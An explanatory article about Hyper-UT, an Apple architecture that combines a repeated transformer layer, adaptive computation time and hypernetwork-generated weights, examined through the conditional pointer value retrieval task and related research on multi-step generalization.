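# Hyper-UT: Samira Abnar and colleagues' Apple research on adaptive, modular transformers and task complexity

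## The question and the test task

Hyper-UT is a neural-network architecture for problems in which some inputs take many more steps to solve than others. It changes the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, by repeating a layer as often as an input needs and generating new weights for the layer at each repetition. Abnar, Saremi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Adaptivity and Modularity for Efficient Generalization over Task Complexity*, a preprint of 13 October that year. All eleven authors, including Josh Susskind and Samy Bengio, worked at Apple. Samira Abnar, the first author, had earlier studied how information moves through transformers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods for estimating how much a layer draws on each piece of the input.

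The Apple group wanted to know whether a transformer trained on problems that take a few sequential steps can solve problems of the same kind that take more, which is called complexity generalization here. Language models could already partly get around the difficulty of longer problems by writing out their intermediate steps, known as chain of thought. Abnar and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which could count the prime numbers in a range only if the user first asked it to list them. They wanted a network that carries out such a chain in its layers, without writing out the steps.

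### Depth, shared weights and capacity

A transformer turns its input into a row of vectors, one for each token (a fragment of text or, in the main experiments here, a number). Each layer then updates those vectors in two steps. First, attention brings information from other positions into each vector. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026), in *Hyperloop Transformers*, write a stack of such layers as nested functions. Four layers are F₄(F₃(F₂(F₁(X)))), where X is the row of vectors and each F is a layer with its own weights.

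The designers fix the number of layers in that expression before training, so a one-step problem passes through as many layers as a nine-step problem. Such a network might still do its useful computation in fewer layers on easy inputs than on hard ones, but there is little evidence for this. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of language models, one of which found no systematic difference in relative depth use between easy and hard tasks.

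Depth matters most when each step needs the result of the previous one. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) examines questions that chain k lookups, such as finding the employer of a named person's sister. The models resolved these chains layer by layer. The paper also shows that when the attention pattern does not depend on the person named, the product of layers, width, attention heads and numerical precision must grow at least linearly with k. In that case, longer chains need more layers if the other quantities are fixed.

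With parameter sharing, the network stores one layer instead of separate weights for each, and applies it repeatedly, F₁(F₁(F₁(F₁(X)))), so depth grows without new parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Such a network is now generally called a looped transformer; Zeitoun and colleagues also list the terms universal, recursive and recurrent-depth transformer. In the Apple paper, Universal Transformer, or UT, means a version that also has a learned stopping rule. Sharing is attractive for longer problems because a layer that has learned to carry out one lookup could carry out five more if run five more times. In an unshared stack, the deeper layers have their own weights, and training on short chains may not train them to carry out the later steps.

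Sharing weights across layers reduces a model's capacity, meaning how much it can store and represent, which its number of parameters roughly indicates. In the 20-layer models of *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), the first two and last two layers stay separate, and a smaller block is repeated to supply the 16 in between. Repeating that block two, four or eight times leaves about 61%, 41% or 31% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width. Computation does not shrink to match, because the network still has to execute every loop, as Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues point out in *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026). If all layers share their weights, restoring the lost parameters means widening the shared layer, which increases the computation in every repetition. Hyper-UT is an attempt to avoid this trade-off between capacity and computation.

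Abnar and colleagues based the design on the conjecture that a network generalizes on multi-step problems when it can break them into reusable components and compose these both systematically (replacing one operation with another inside a structure) and productively (building complex operations out of simpler ones). Adaptive depth would then set how many steps the network takes, and modularity would set which operation it performs at each step.

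### Following pointers

The test task derives from pointer value retrieval (PVR), which Zhang, Raghu and colleagues devised in *Pointer Value Retrieval* (2021) to test whether networks learn a rule or merely match new inputs to similar training examples. Samy Bengio was also an author of that paper. In the simplest version, the input is a row of numbers, and the first is a pointer that gives the position of the answer among the rest. In an example with eleven digits, the pointer is 3, which picks out the fourth of the remaining ten digits, a 6, because positions are counted from zero.

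A network can score perfectly on its training data without having learned this rule. Zhang and colleagues built a version of the task from four images in a square, with the top-left digit as the pointer. During training, they kept certain digits out of certain places; for example, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at top right. Two standard image-recognition networks reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below chance on test images that contained only the missing combinations. They had learned that a pointer to the top right never goes with the answers 1, 2 or 3, which was true of all the training images. This is a good reason to test outside the range of the training data, as the Apple group does.

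Zhang and colleagues made PVR harder by letting the pointer select a window of several numbers, which the network must combine, for example by adding them and keeping the last digit. That widens the second stage but leaves the number of stages at two. Conditional PVR, or C-PVR, varies the number of stages instead. Every element can now act as a pointer, and the network must go from element to element until a condition fails. Abnar and colleagues had two aims: the minimum number of steps should differ between examples, and nobody should be able to identify it before processing the sequence. They define the task by five components:

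- an input, which is a sequence a[1], …, a[L] of L integers between 1 and K;
- an output, which is one integer between 1 and K;
- a pointer function, which turns an element into a position;
- a value function, which turns an element into an answer;
- a halting condition.

In the plain variant, K equals L and both functions return the element unchanged. In the modulus variant, the value function is x mod L, the remainder when x is divided by L.

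In the plain variant, with the sequence [3, 5, 4, 7, 2, 8, 1, 6], position 1 holds a 3, so the path jumps to position 3. That position holds a 4, so the path jumps to position 4, which holds a 7, and then to position 7, which holds a 1. Since 1 is not greater than 7, the next jump would lead backwards, so the path stops and the answer is 1. The path skips the elements 5, 2, 8 and 6. Because every jump goes forward, a path can never return to a position it has already visited.

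Two details in the printed definition need correcting before anyone could program it. First, the paper gives the halting condition as get_pointer(a[i]) > i, but this is the condition for continuing, since it holds as long as the path moves forward. Abnar and colleagues explain beside it that retrieval continues until the path no longer moves forward. Second, the definition applies the modulus only to the value function, but the pointers need it too. In the main experiments the elements run up to 1,000 and there are only 100 positions, so an element of 734 would point far past the end of the sequence unless the network first reduced it to 34.

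The paper gives no rule for counting hops either. Here, each forward jump counts as one hop, so the path above, through positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, has three. Ordinary PVR is then a one-hop problem, which fits the paper's use of one hop as the lowest level. Counting the positions visited instead would add one to every hop count.

C-PVR tests the part of the conjecture about repeating an operation more cleanly than the part about combining different operations. Every hop is the same operation, so a network that can repeat an operation has most of what it needs and has little need to switch to another. A hop contains smaller steps (reduce the number, compare it with the current position, fetch the next element), and a modular network might use different weights for each. But if a modular network beats a plain repeated layer on this task, added capacity explains the gain about as well as better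 composition does.

### Long chains are rare

Random sequences seldom contain long paths. Suppose that each element is independent and equally likely to point to any of the L positions. A path of at least k hops visits k positions in increasing order, chosen from the L − 1 positions after the first. For any one such choice, k particular elements must each hold exactly the right pointer, which has probability 1/L^k. No two choices can occur together, so the probabilities add up:

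P(at least k hops) = C(L − 1, k) / L^k

Here C(L − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of L − 1. The result is close to 1/k! when k is much smaller than L.

With L = 100, nearly half of all sequences reach two hops, about 3.8% reach four, about 0.7% reach five, and fewer than 2 in a million reach nine. The main experiments train on one to four hops and test on up to nine, with 50,000 examples in each test set. Filling one such set by drawing sequences at random and keeping only those with exactly nine hops would take some 32 billion draws. The long examples must therefore come either from heavy selection or from construction, where the programmer picks the path first, writes in its pointers and fills the other positions at random. The frequencies and the number of draws are calculated from the task's definition, since Abnar and colleagues do not explain how they balanced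 their sets.

The same arithmetic limits how well the task can hide the number of steps. A long path has to begin with a short jump, or it runs out of room. In random sequences of 100 elements, the first jump lands on average at about position 67 when the path has exactly one hop, and at about position 11 when it has exactly nine. The first element therefore gives a rough hint of the path's length, unless the sets were built to remove it. A network could use that hint to guess how much depth it needs, but it would still have to follow the path to get the answer.

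### More steps without longer inputs

All sequences in an experiment have the same length, regardless of their number of hops. Abnar and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, longer inputs introduce separate difficulties with representing position. Their models learn a separate vector for each position, so a model trained on 100 numbers would have no trained vector for the 101st. Second, a transformer automatically does more computation on a longer input, which would make it hard to tell whether the network had used more computation because the problem needed it. Because the length is fixed, C-PVR provides no evidence about generalization to longer inputs.

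In other multi-hop tasks, the number of steps and the length of the input often grow together. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trains models on chains of facts and uses the term "depth extrapolation" for success on longer chains than those in training. The prompt names every relation in the chain, so each extra hop adds a token, and the hops can be counted from the prompt. Terminology can also obscure the difference between steps and length. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines length generalization as low error on problems of arbitrarily large "complexity", provided that the training problems were complex enough. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking whether the number of steps, the input length or both increased.

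The proposal closest to the Apple group's notion comes from Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) at Sharif University of Technology. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, they define reasoning ability as "complexity out-of-distribution" generalization: a model has it if it maintains its performance on test problems whose solutions are necessarily more complex than any in training. Like the Apple group, they distinguish complexity from length, since a long string of one repeated letter is trivial while a short logic puzzle may take many steps.

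Samiei and colleagues formally define the computational complexity of a problem as the length of the shortest program that produces the answer y from the input x, written K(y | x). In C-PVR, one short program (follow the pointers until they stop moving forward) solves every example. It runs longer on a nine-hop sequence than on a one-hop sequence, but the program itself is no longer. So under the formal definition, the test examples need not be more complex than the training examples. They are more complex only when complexity is measured by the number of reasoning steps, which Samiei and colleagues use as a practical proxy because K(y | x) is uncomputable.

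Even the number of steps depends on the method. A transformer works on all positions at once, so each position could look up where its target points and adopt that as its own new pointer. One round turns single jumps into double jumps, and the next turns those into quadruple jumps. This way, the three-hop path in the example above takes two rounds, and a nine-hop path would take four. The hop count is therefore best treated as a ranking of examples by difficulty for a network that follows pointers one at a time. The shallowest network that the Apple group trained from scratch has 12 layers, which in principle is enough for nine hops by either method, so a failure at nine hops would more likely reflect what the network had learned than a shortage of layers.

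## How Hyper-UT works

Hyper-UT takes its repeated layer and stopping rule from the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Universal Transformers*. A second network supplies the layer's weights. In the Apple group's main experiments, the model turns each of the 100 numbers in a C-PVR sequence into a vector with 384 entries and runs the layer on all 100 vectors up to 64 times.

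### The repeated layer and its stopping rule

Write H(t) for the 100 vectors after t repetitions. Dehghani and colleagues compute each repetition in two stages:

X = H(t − 1) + P(t)

A = LayerNorm(X + Attention(X))

H(t) = LayerNorm(A + MLP(A))

LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard range. P(t) is a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that encodes the position and the repetition number, so the same weights can act somewhat differently on the second repetition than on the tenth. Abnar and colleagues list only learned position vectors among their settings, so it is unclear whether their models also receive the repetition number.

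The stopping rule is Adaptive Computation Time (ACT). Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, devised it for networks that process a sequence one element at a time, and Dehghani and colleagues apply it to every token separately. Take a single token, and let s_n be its vector after n steps. A small extra unit turns that vector into a halting probability between 0 and 1:

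h_n = σ(w · s_n + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. The token stops at step N, the first step at which the running total h_1 + … + h_N reaches the threshold 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant. The last step then receives whatever probability the earlier steps left over, which Graves calls the remainder:

R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_(N−1))

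The output is a weighted average of the vectors from all the steps, p_1 s_1 + … + p_N s_N. Each weight p_n equals h_n, except the last, p_N, which equals R so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose ε is 0.01, the value Graves used, and the halting probabilities come out as 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Step | Halting probability | Running total | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
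| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 4, so the token stops there with a remainder of 0.2. The constant ε makes it possible for a token to stop after one step. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so with a threshold of exactly 1, every token would need at least two steps.

Nothing so far penalizes the network for using every available step. Graves therefore adds a ponder cost of N + R to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In the example, the ponder cost is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2. N is a whole number, so it has no slope for training to follow. Graves treats it as a constant, and training reduces only R. This raises the first three probabilities, and the cost falls gradually from 4.2 towards 4.01. Once those three add up to 0.99, the token stops at step 3 and the cost drops suddenly. If all of the increase came from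 the third probability (0.1, 0.3, 0.59), the new remainder would be 0.6 and the new cost 3.6.

Graves found that penalizing the expected number of steps instead leaves a loophole. Networks trained this way put nearly all the probability on the first step, continued for several more with almost no added penalty, and made the final vectors so large that they dominated the average despite their low probability.

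A multiplier, λ, sets how heavily the ponder cost is weighted relative to errors. Graves calls it τ, but τ has a different meaning below. He had to choose the multiplier by hand and found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to it. On one test, which was to determine whether a row of up to 64 bits contained an odd number of ones, the average error was almost 40% without ACT and below 5% with multipliers of 0.03 or less. Abnar and colleagues report neither λ nor ε for their models, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce their average depths.

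There is also some doubt about which version of the rule they used. Dehghani and colleagues describe a token that has stopped as simply copying its vector forward until all the others have stopped too. The code in their appendix freezes only the token's output and continues to update the vector to which other tokens attend. The code also replaces Graves's weighted sum with a running blend:

new result = p_n s_n + (1 − p_n) × previous result

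Each new step shrinks the contribution of the earlier ones. With the example's weights, the four vectors contribute about 0.03, 0.14, 0.32 and 0.20, which adds up to only 0.70 and favours the later steps. Abnar and colleagues cite both papers without saying which formula they followed.

### The capacity problem in numbers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Universal Reasoning Model* that capacity and computation are rigidly coupled in an ordinary transformer, because both grow in proportion to the number of layers. Sharing one layer breaks this coupling but greatly reduces capacity.

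The Apple group's models have a hidden size of 384 (the length of each token's vector), and the MLP expands each vector to 1,536 entries, then reduces it back to 384. One layer contains about 1.77 million weights, a third of them in attention and the rest in the MLP. A stack of 32 such layers with separate weights has about 57 million, while a Universal Transformer has 1.77 million however often it repeats its layer. The group also trained UT Wide, a Universal Transformer with twice the width. Its layer has four times as many weights, about 7.1 million, but each repetition also takes roughly four times as many multiplications per token.

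### The hyper-module

A hypernetwork is a network that generates the weights of another network, called the main network. Ha, Dai and Le introduced the name in *HyperNetworks* (2016) and presented the method as relaxed weight-sharing, a compromise between using one set of weights for every layer and storing a separate set for each. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), the hypernetwork learns from the main network's errors on its task. Training therefore changes the generated weights only indirectly.

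Early hypernetworks were often meant to save parameters. In one test on handwritten digits, Ha and colleagues used a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters to generate 12,544 weights from a vector of four numbers. Accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for ordinary weights. Hyper-UT instead uses a hypernetwork to give a single repeated layer access to more parameters.

Abnar and colleagues call their hypernetwork a hyper-module. It replaces the dense layers (the multiplications by a weight matrix) in both attention and the MLP. Different parts of the layer have separate hyper-modules, but each hyper-module serves every repetition. It has three components:

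- a pool of M learned embeddings, each split into a key k_m and a value v_m;
- an attention-based router, which compares the current input with the keys and scores each entry in the pool;
- a weight generator, a linear layer that turns the blended values into a full weight matrix.

The paper describes these components in words and a diagram, so the notation here is supplied. Let q be the representation of the input at the current repetition, K the matrix whose rows are the keys, and G the generator's matrix. Then

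s = softmax(Kq / τ)

z = s_1 v_1 + … + s_M v_M

vec(W) = Gz

Softmax turns the raw comparisons into positive scores that add up to 1. A low temperature τ gives nearly all of that total to the best match, while a high τ makes the scores nearly equal. The vector z is the blended embedding, and vec(W) is the weight matrix W written out as one long column. The use of softmax is an inference from the paper's mention of attention, interpolation and a router temperature.

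The generator is linear, so it makes no difference whether the values are blended before or after passing through it. Let B_m be the matrix that G produces from v_m alone. Then

W = s_1 B_1 + … + s_M B_M

The B matrices do not depend on the input and stay fixed after training, so the weights at each repetition are always a weighted average of the same M matrices, and only the proportions vary. If the router gave the same scores to every input at every repetition, the hyper-module would reduce to a single shared matrix and Hyper-UT would be a plain Universal Transformer.

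The layer as a whole is more flexible than an average of M layers, because it applies a nonlinear function between its two MLP matrices and multiplies generated queries by generated keys in attention. But the hyper-module cannot produce an operation whose matrices lie outside the range the pool spans. This may not matter much for C-PVR, since every hop repeats the same few operations.

Image-recognition researchers had used this kind of mixing earlier. *CondConv* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2019) replaced fixed filters with a weighted combination of several filters, computed separately for each image. One of its experiments is relevant to Hyper-UT, which scores the pool again at every repetition. A small network that computed new mixing weights at each layer reached 62.0% accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark. When the researchers computed the weights once and used them in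 all later layers, accuracy fell to 56.5%. Sharing the weights between every other layer gave 62.5%, so neighbouring layers may not need separate mixtures.

### Mixing matrices and choosing experts

Most large modular models today use a mixture of experts instead. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, gave this design its modern form: a layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a gating network scores them for each token. The output is

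y = G(x)_1 E_1(x) + … + G(x)_n E_n(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)_i is its score. (This G is the gating network, unrelated to the generator above.) All but the top few scores are set to zero, and the model does not run experts whose score is zero. With about 4 of 4,096 experts active per input, Shazeer and colleagues reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, by 24% compared with models that did the same amount of computation.

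The proportions have since become more extreme. In Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists DeepSeek V4-Pro as using 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, about 3%. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts still have to be held in memory, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes.

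At each repetition, Hyper-UT blends all the matrices in its pool and multiplies the tokens by only the one blended matrix. For a single dense layer, this gives the same result as running all the matrices separately and averaging their outputs in the same proportions. Yang and colleagues prove this equivalence for their filters.

Soft mixing is also easier to train. Choosing an expert is a discrete decision that provides no gradient to train on, so models that do this often need approximate gradients. In *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023) avoided the problem by averaging the experts' weights, as Hyper-UT does. Their models outperformed ones that learned to choose experts through approximate gradients.

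Averaging adds computation, though, and how much depends on how often the model does it. Muqeeth and colleagues calculate that averaging once for a whole input adds little, because the extra computation is spread over hundreds of tokens. Averaging separately for every token would take about as much computation as running every expert, so they restrict their method to one routing choice per input. Abnar and colleagues do not report which option they used. They refer only to "some representation of the input" at the current layer, which could mean a single token's vector or a summary of all 100 tokens.

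The router seems much more likely to work from a summary than from each token separately. Going by the totals Abnar and colleagues report for an image-classification version of Hyper-UT, one repetition takes about 1.7 billion operations, compared with 1.5 billion for a layer of an ordinary vision transformer. The first figure is rough because the reported layer counts are rounded. Generating separate matrices for each token would have multiplied the number of operations many times over. But if the router does work from a summary, every token receives the same weights at a given repetition. One position could then reduce a number to a pointer while another fetches the next element only insofar as the same matrices act differently on different vectors.

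### What the generator costs

On C-PVR, Hyper-UT uses a hidden size of 384, an MLP size of 1,536, six attention heads, at most 64 layers, a router temperature of 1.0 and 32 × 3 modules. The last figure probably means a pool of 32 modules for each of three parts of the layer: the projections that enter attention, the projection that leaves it, and the MLP. The image version generates only two of these parts and uses 128 × 2 modules. Abnar and colleagues do not report the embedding size, which determines most of the parameter count.

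A 384 × 1,536 matrix has 589,824 entries. The generator produces each one from the blended embedding z, so it needs 589,824 weights for every entry in z. If z has 64 entries, an assumed but ordinary size, the generator needs about 37.7 million parameters for that matrix. It needs about 113 million for all the dense matrices in the layer, exactly as many as 64 separate layers would contain.

Abnar and colleagues introduced the generator to avoid storing a full-sized matrix for every module, but it saves parameters only if the embeddings have fewer entries than there are modules. Storing 32 matrices directly would take 18.9 million parameters, half as many as the generator with 64-entry embeddings, and the stored matrices could represent every mixture that the generator can. *WeightNet* (2020) also connects stored weights to generated ones. It explains that mixing several stored filters is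 the same operation as passing the mixing scores through one fully connected layer, and that memory use grows with the number of filters.

Generating the matrix also adds computation. Under the same assumption, generating it once takes 37.7 million multiplications, while applying it to 100 tokens takes 59 million. If the model generates one matrix per input, this part of the layer needs about 64% more computation, which is a moderate increase. If it generated one per token, generating the matrices would take 64 times as much computation as applying them.

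In 2016, Ha and colleagues ran into the memory problem with their first design for recurrent networks, which also built each weight matrix as a linear combination of full-sized matrices. They found the design often impractical because its memory use grew in proportion to the size of the embedding.

Abnar and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can become a bottleneck in larger models. They suggest predicting factorized weights, meaning two thin matrices whose product is the full one, and leave this to future work. Suppose the first factor is 384 × 16 and the second is 16 × 1,536. Together they have 30,720 entries, so a generator with 64-entry embeddings needs about 2.0 million parameters, roughly a nineteenth of the earlier figure. The following counts cover one 384 × 1,536 matrix and leave out the small embeddings themselves:

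| Source of the matrix | Stored parameters |
|---|---|
| One shared matrix, as in the Universal Transformer | 0.6 million |
| 32 matrices stored directly | 18.9 million |
| Generator, 16-entry embeddings | 9.4 million |
| Generator, 64-entry embeddings | 37.7 million |
| Generator of two thin factors, 64-entry embeddings | 2.0 million |

The thin factors restrict the layer because everything that passes through them must first fit into 16 numbers, however wide the layer is on either side. Factorizing also ends the simple averaging described above, because if the generator blends both factors, their product combines each module's first factor with every module's second factor. A designer could keep one full shared matrix and add the thin product to it as a correction, which would preserve the layer's width but require another 0.6 million parameters.

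### FiLM and Perceiver-style latents

The Apple group compared the hyper-module with two other ways of making the repeated layer modular. The first is FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, designed it for answering questions about images: a network that processes the question adjusts another network that processes the image. For each feature F_c, meaning one entry or channel of the intermediate result, it supplies a scale γ_c and a shift β_c:

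FiLM(F_c) = γ_c F_c + β_c

A scale of zero switches a feature off, and a negative scale inverts it. In the Apple version, called UT+FiLM, an MLP predicts the scales and shifts from the current representation of the input, so they can change at every repetition.

Perez and colleagues note that FiLM is a form of hypernetwork, because scaling an output feature has the same effect as scaling the corresponding row of the weight matrix that produced it. Ha and colleagues had used row scaling to address the memory problem. FiLM requires far fewer generated numbers than a whole matrix would. A dense layer with 1,536 outputs needs only 3,072, two for each output. FiLM can make a feature stronger or weaker but cannot change the combination of inputs it draws on, whereas the hyper-module can blend in a matrix that computes a different feature.

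The other alternative, UPT, borrows from the Perceiver. *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) presents a transformer designed to handle very large inputs, such as the 50,176 pixels of an image. Ordinary attention compares every element with every other, which takes too much computation at that size. The Perceiver instead uses attention to gather information from the input into a small array of learned vectors, called latents (512 of them, for example). Most of the computation then takes place among the latents.

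At each repetition, Abnar and colleagues' model performs an extra attention step over 128 latent vectors, which all repetitions share. The latents are not used for compression, since 100 numbers don't need it. Abnar and colleagues interpret each latent as a module. If the tokens look up the latents, as this description suggests, the latents add content to the token vectors and leave the layer's own weights unchanged. The latents add little capacity. At the model's width of 384, all 128 would contain about 49,000 numbers, less than a tenth of a 384 × 1,536 matrix. The extra attention step also has its own weights.

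## Results on problems that need more steps than the training examples

The main experiment used the modulus variant of C-PVR, with sequences of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000. Abnar and colleagues trained each model from scratch for 250 epochs, on about 450,000 examples of each hop count from one to four, and tested it on up to nine hops. The paper reports the accuracies only as curves, so the comparisons below give the direction of each effect but not its size.

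### What each change did

The standard transformers lost accuracy fastest as the number of hops grew. Going from 12 to 64 layers increased the number of weights in the layers from 21 million to about 113 million but barely improved accuracy on longer chains.

Sharing one layer across all 32 repetitions improved generalization significantly, even though it removed 31 of every 32 layer weights. Adding ACT, the learned stopping rule, to an unshared 32-layer stack left accuracy unchanged, but the model used fewer layers. The Universal Transformer (UT), which has both sharing and ACT, generalized better than the model with sharing alone.

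All three kinds of modularity improved on UT, and Hyper-UT had the best overall results. Doubling UT's width also improved accuracy.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy on longer chains | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformers | 12, 32 or 64, separate | Lowest; extra layers made no significant difference | Always the full stack |
| ACT alone | Up to 32, separate | Same as the standard 32-layer model | Below 32 |
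| Sharing alone | 32, shared | Clearly above the standard models | Always 32 |
| UT | Up to 64, shared | Above sharing alone | Varies |
| UT Wide | Up to 64, shared, double width | Above UT | Varies |
| UT+FiLM | Up to 64, shared | Above UT | Below UT, and follows hops more closely |
| UPT | Up to 64, shared | Above UT | Varies |
| Hyper-UT | Up to 64, generated weights | Best overall | Most efficient, and follows hops more closely than UT |

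Abnar and colleagues call a model's allocation of computation "fair" if the number of layers it uses rises with the number of hops. UT+FiLM and Hyper-UT were both fairer than UT and used fewer layers. Using fewer layers does not necessarily mean less computation, because Hyper-UT also has to generate weights at each repetition. The group reports no operation counts for C-PVR.

The averages are also hard to interpret, because ACT stops each of the 100 tokens separately and a longer path visits more of them. If tokens on the path always ran for ten repetitions and all the others for two, the average would rise from 2.16 at one hop to 2.80 at nine, even though no token ran longer on the harder example. Depth counts for the tokens on the path would show whether those tokens run longer on harder examples, but the published curves show only averages.

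Abnar and colleagues also tracked one Hyper-UT model's accuracy during training and found that it learned examples with fewer hops first. The training set contained equal numbers of examples for each hop count, so the rarity of long chains cannot explain this order. The order suggests that hop count is a sensible measure of difficulty for these networks. It doesn't show which method they learned, because longer paths would be harder whether the networks followed pointers one at a time or doubled the jumps. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, saw the same easy-to-hard order in repeated-layer models trained on arithmetic expressions and dependency graphs.

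### Which gains have a clear cause

The effect of sharing is the best established, because the two 32-layer models differ only in that. The cause of UT's advantage over the shared 32-layer model is less clear, because UT has ACT and can also run for up to 64 repetitions, and the group did not train a shared 64-layer model without ACT.

ACT also averages the vectors from all the steps, which can help regardless of when the model stops. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a Universal Transformer on very hard Sudoku puzzles, with three runs per setting. It solved 56.9% of the puzzles with ACT and 53.4% with a fixed 18 steps. The fixed-depth runs ranged from 44.9% to 63.4%, while the ACT runs stayed within about one percentage point of each other. Sapunov attributes this consistency to the averaging.

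Hyper-UT's gain over UT is also hard to interpret, because Hyper-UT has more capacity as well as changing weights. UT Wide was the obvious control, and Abnar and colleagues take its improvement as confirmation that capacity was a major problem for UT. But UT Wide has only about 7.1 million weights in its layer, while Hyper-UT's weight generators would need about 28 million even with small 16-entry embeddings. A better control would be a Hyper-UT whose router ignored the input and used a fixed mixture for each repetition. If that model did as well as the real one, the gain would not come from choosing weights to suit the input.

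Besides adding parameters, widening UT doubles the length of each token's vector and the number of attention heads, which gives the model more room for intermediate results. Sapunov's experiments suggest that such room can matter on its own. His model solved only 2.5% of the puzzles without memory tokens (extra learned vectors that the model can read and update at every step) and 57.4% with eight of them, although they add only about 4,000 parameters to a model of 3.2 million. So UT Wide may have benefited as much from more working space as from more stored knowledge. Capacity alone is certainly not enough, since the 64-layer standard transformer did not do well.

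Abnar and colleagues mention repeated training runs only for a separate experiment with a pretrained model, and looped transformers can vary a great deal from run to run. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests binary addition on inputs longer than those in training. The standard deviation between runs was 0.005 to 0.009 for ordinary transformers and 0.087 to 0.122 for looped ones. Some looped runs worked far beyond the training lengths, while others failed on inputs only slightly longer. With variation that large, a single run of each model could put UT+FiLM, UPT and Hyper-UT in the wrong order.

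### A lack of depth, or what training finds

Theoretical work supports the earlier estimate that even 12 layers are enough for nine hops. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a closely related task, k-hop induction heads. The model starts at the last symbol of a sequence, finds that symbol's previous occurrence, moves to the symbol after it, and repeats from there. In baebcabebdea, the last symbol is a. Its previous occurrence is followed by b, the one-hop answer. The b before that one is followed by c, the two-hop answer.

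Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant width can make k such hops with

L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Nine hops need five layers. The construction uses the jump-doubling described earlier, so each extra layer roughly doubles the reach.

In C-PVR, the method also needs a way to stop. If every position whose pointer does not lead forward points to itself instead, further jumps from there have no effect, and the network never needs to know how many hops an example has. One layer could prepare the pointers, four rounds of doubling would cover up to 16 hops, and one more layer could fetch the answer. That makes about six layers, half of what the shallowest Apple model had. (This count adapts the construction to C-PVR and is not a theorem from the paper.)

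Training can also find such solutions. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers of two to six layers on sequences of 100 symbols. The four-layer models handled up to four hops, the five-layer models up to eight and the six-layer models up to 16, and their attention patterns resembled the proof's construction. But these models received the hop count as part of the input, and their training data included every hop count up to 16, so they did not have to generalize to one they had never seen.

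The Apple models were trained on at most four hops, which is probably why their depth went unused. Two rounds of doubling are enough for four hops, so training would not teach the later layers of a model whose layers don't share weights to perform the third and fourth rounds. The same problem arises if the model follows pointers one at a time, because no layer has learned the fifth hop or any after it. A shared layer that has learned one round can repeat it. This explanation fits both the failure of extra layers and the success of sharing, though Sanford and colleagues note that no theory yet explains how training arrives at such solutions.

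*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* provides more direct evidence that training matters. For the paper, Microsoft researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on chains of family relations, mostly two to ten hops long, and tested them on chains of 11 to 15 hops. Accuracy fell on the longer chains when they updated all the weights, but not when they used LoRA to make only small, restricted changes to the attention weights. Both versions had the same number of layers.

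The fully trained models also showed the clearest adaptive use of depth, since the correct answer emerged in later layers for longer chains. The researchers suggest that these models had learned to use all their depth on the training problems, leaving none for longer ones. A model can therefore adapt its depth to a problem's complexity without generalizing to more complex problems. These results are only loosely comparable with those on C-PVR, because each hop adds a sentence to the story, and the longer stories contain more sibling relations, which often leave the answer unchanged.

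### Writing the steps after the answer

Abnar and colleagues also tested whether a pretrained language model could generalize by writing out its steps. They fine-tuned small versions of T5, Google's text-to-text model, on one to four hops and tested them on up to nine. The sequences had 30 numbers, with values up to 300 in the modulus variant. They trained on 100,000 examples for the plain variant and 160,000 for the modulus variant, and repeated each experiment three times.

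Without written steps, T5 did much better than guessing on five or more hops, but its accuracy declined as the chains grew longer. In the other condition, the model had to produce a target of this form:

LABEL # SCRATCH-PAD

The label is the answer, and the scratch-pad lists the values along the path, ending with the answer again. For the eight-number example from the first section, the target would be roughly "1 # 3 4 7 1".

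Training with this format improved accuracy when the group graded the last token of the scratch-pad, but reduced it when they graded the label. The order of the target explains much of this. T5 writes from left to right and the label comes first, so the steps in the scratch-pad cannot help it produce the label. They can help with the scratch-pad's last token, which comes at the end, like the answer in ordinary chain of thought.

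The errors fit this explanation. At every hop count, the most common error was a wrong label followed by a perfect scratch-pad. The network could thus follow the path when each step was written out, but could not always do so within its layers. It is less clear why the labels were less accurate than in the runs without a scratch-pad. Perhaps most of the training signal came from the scratch-pad tokens, which left less pressure to get the label right.

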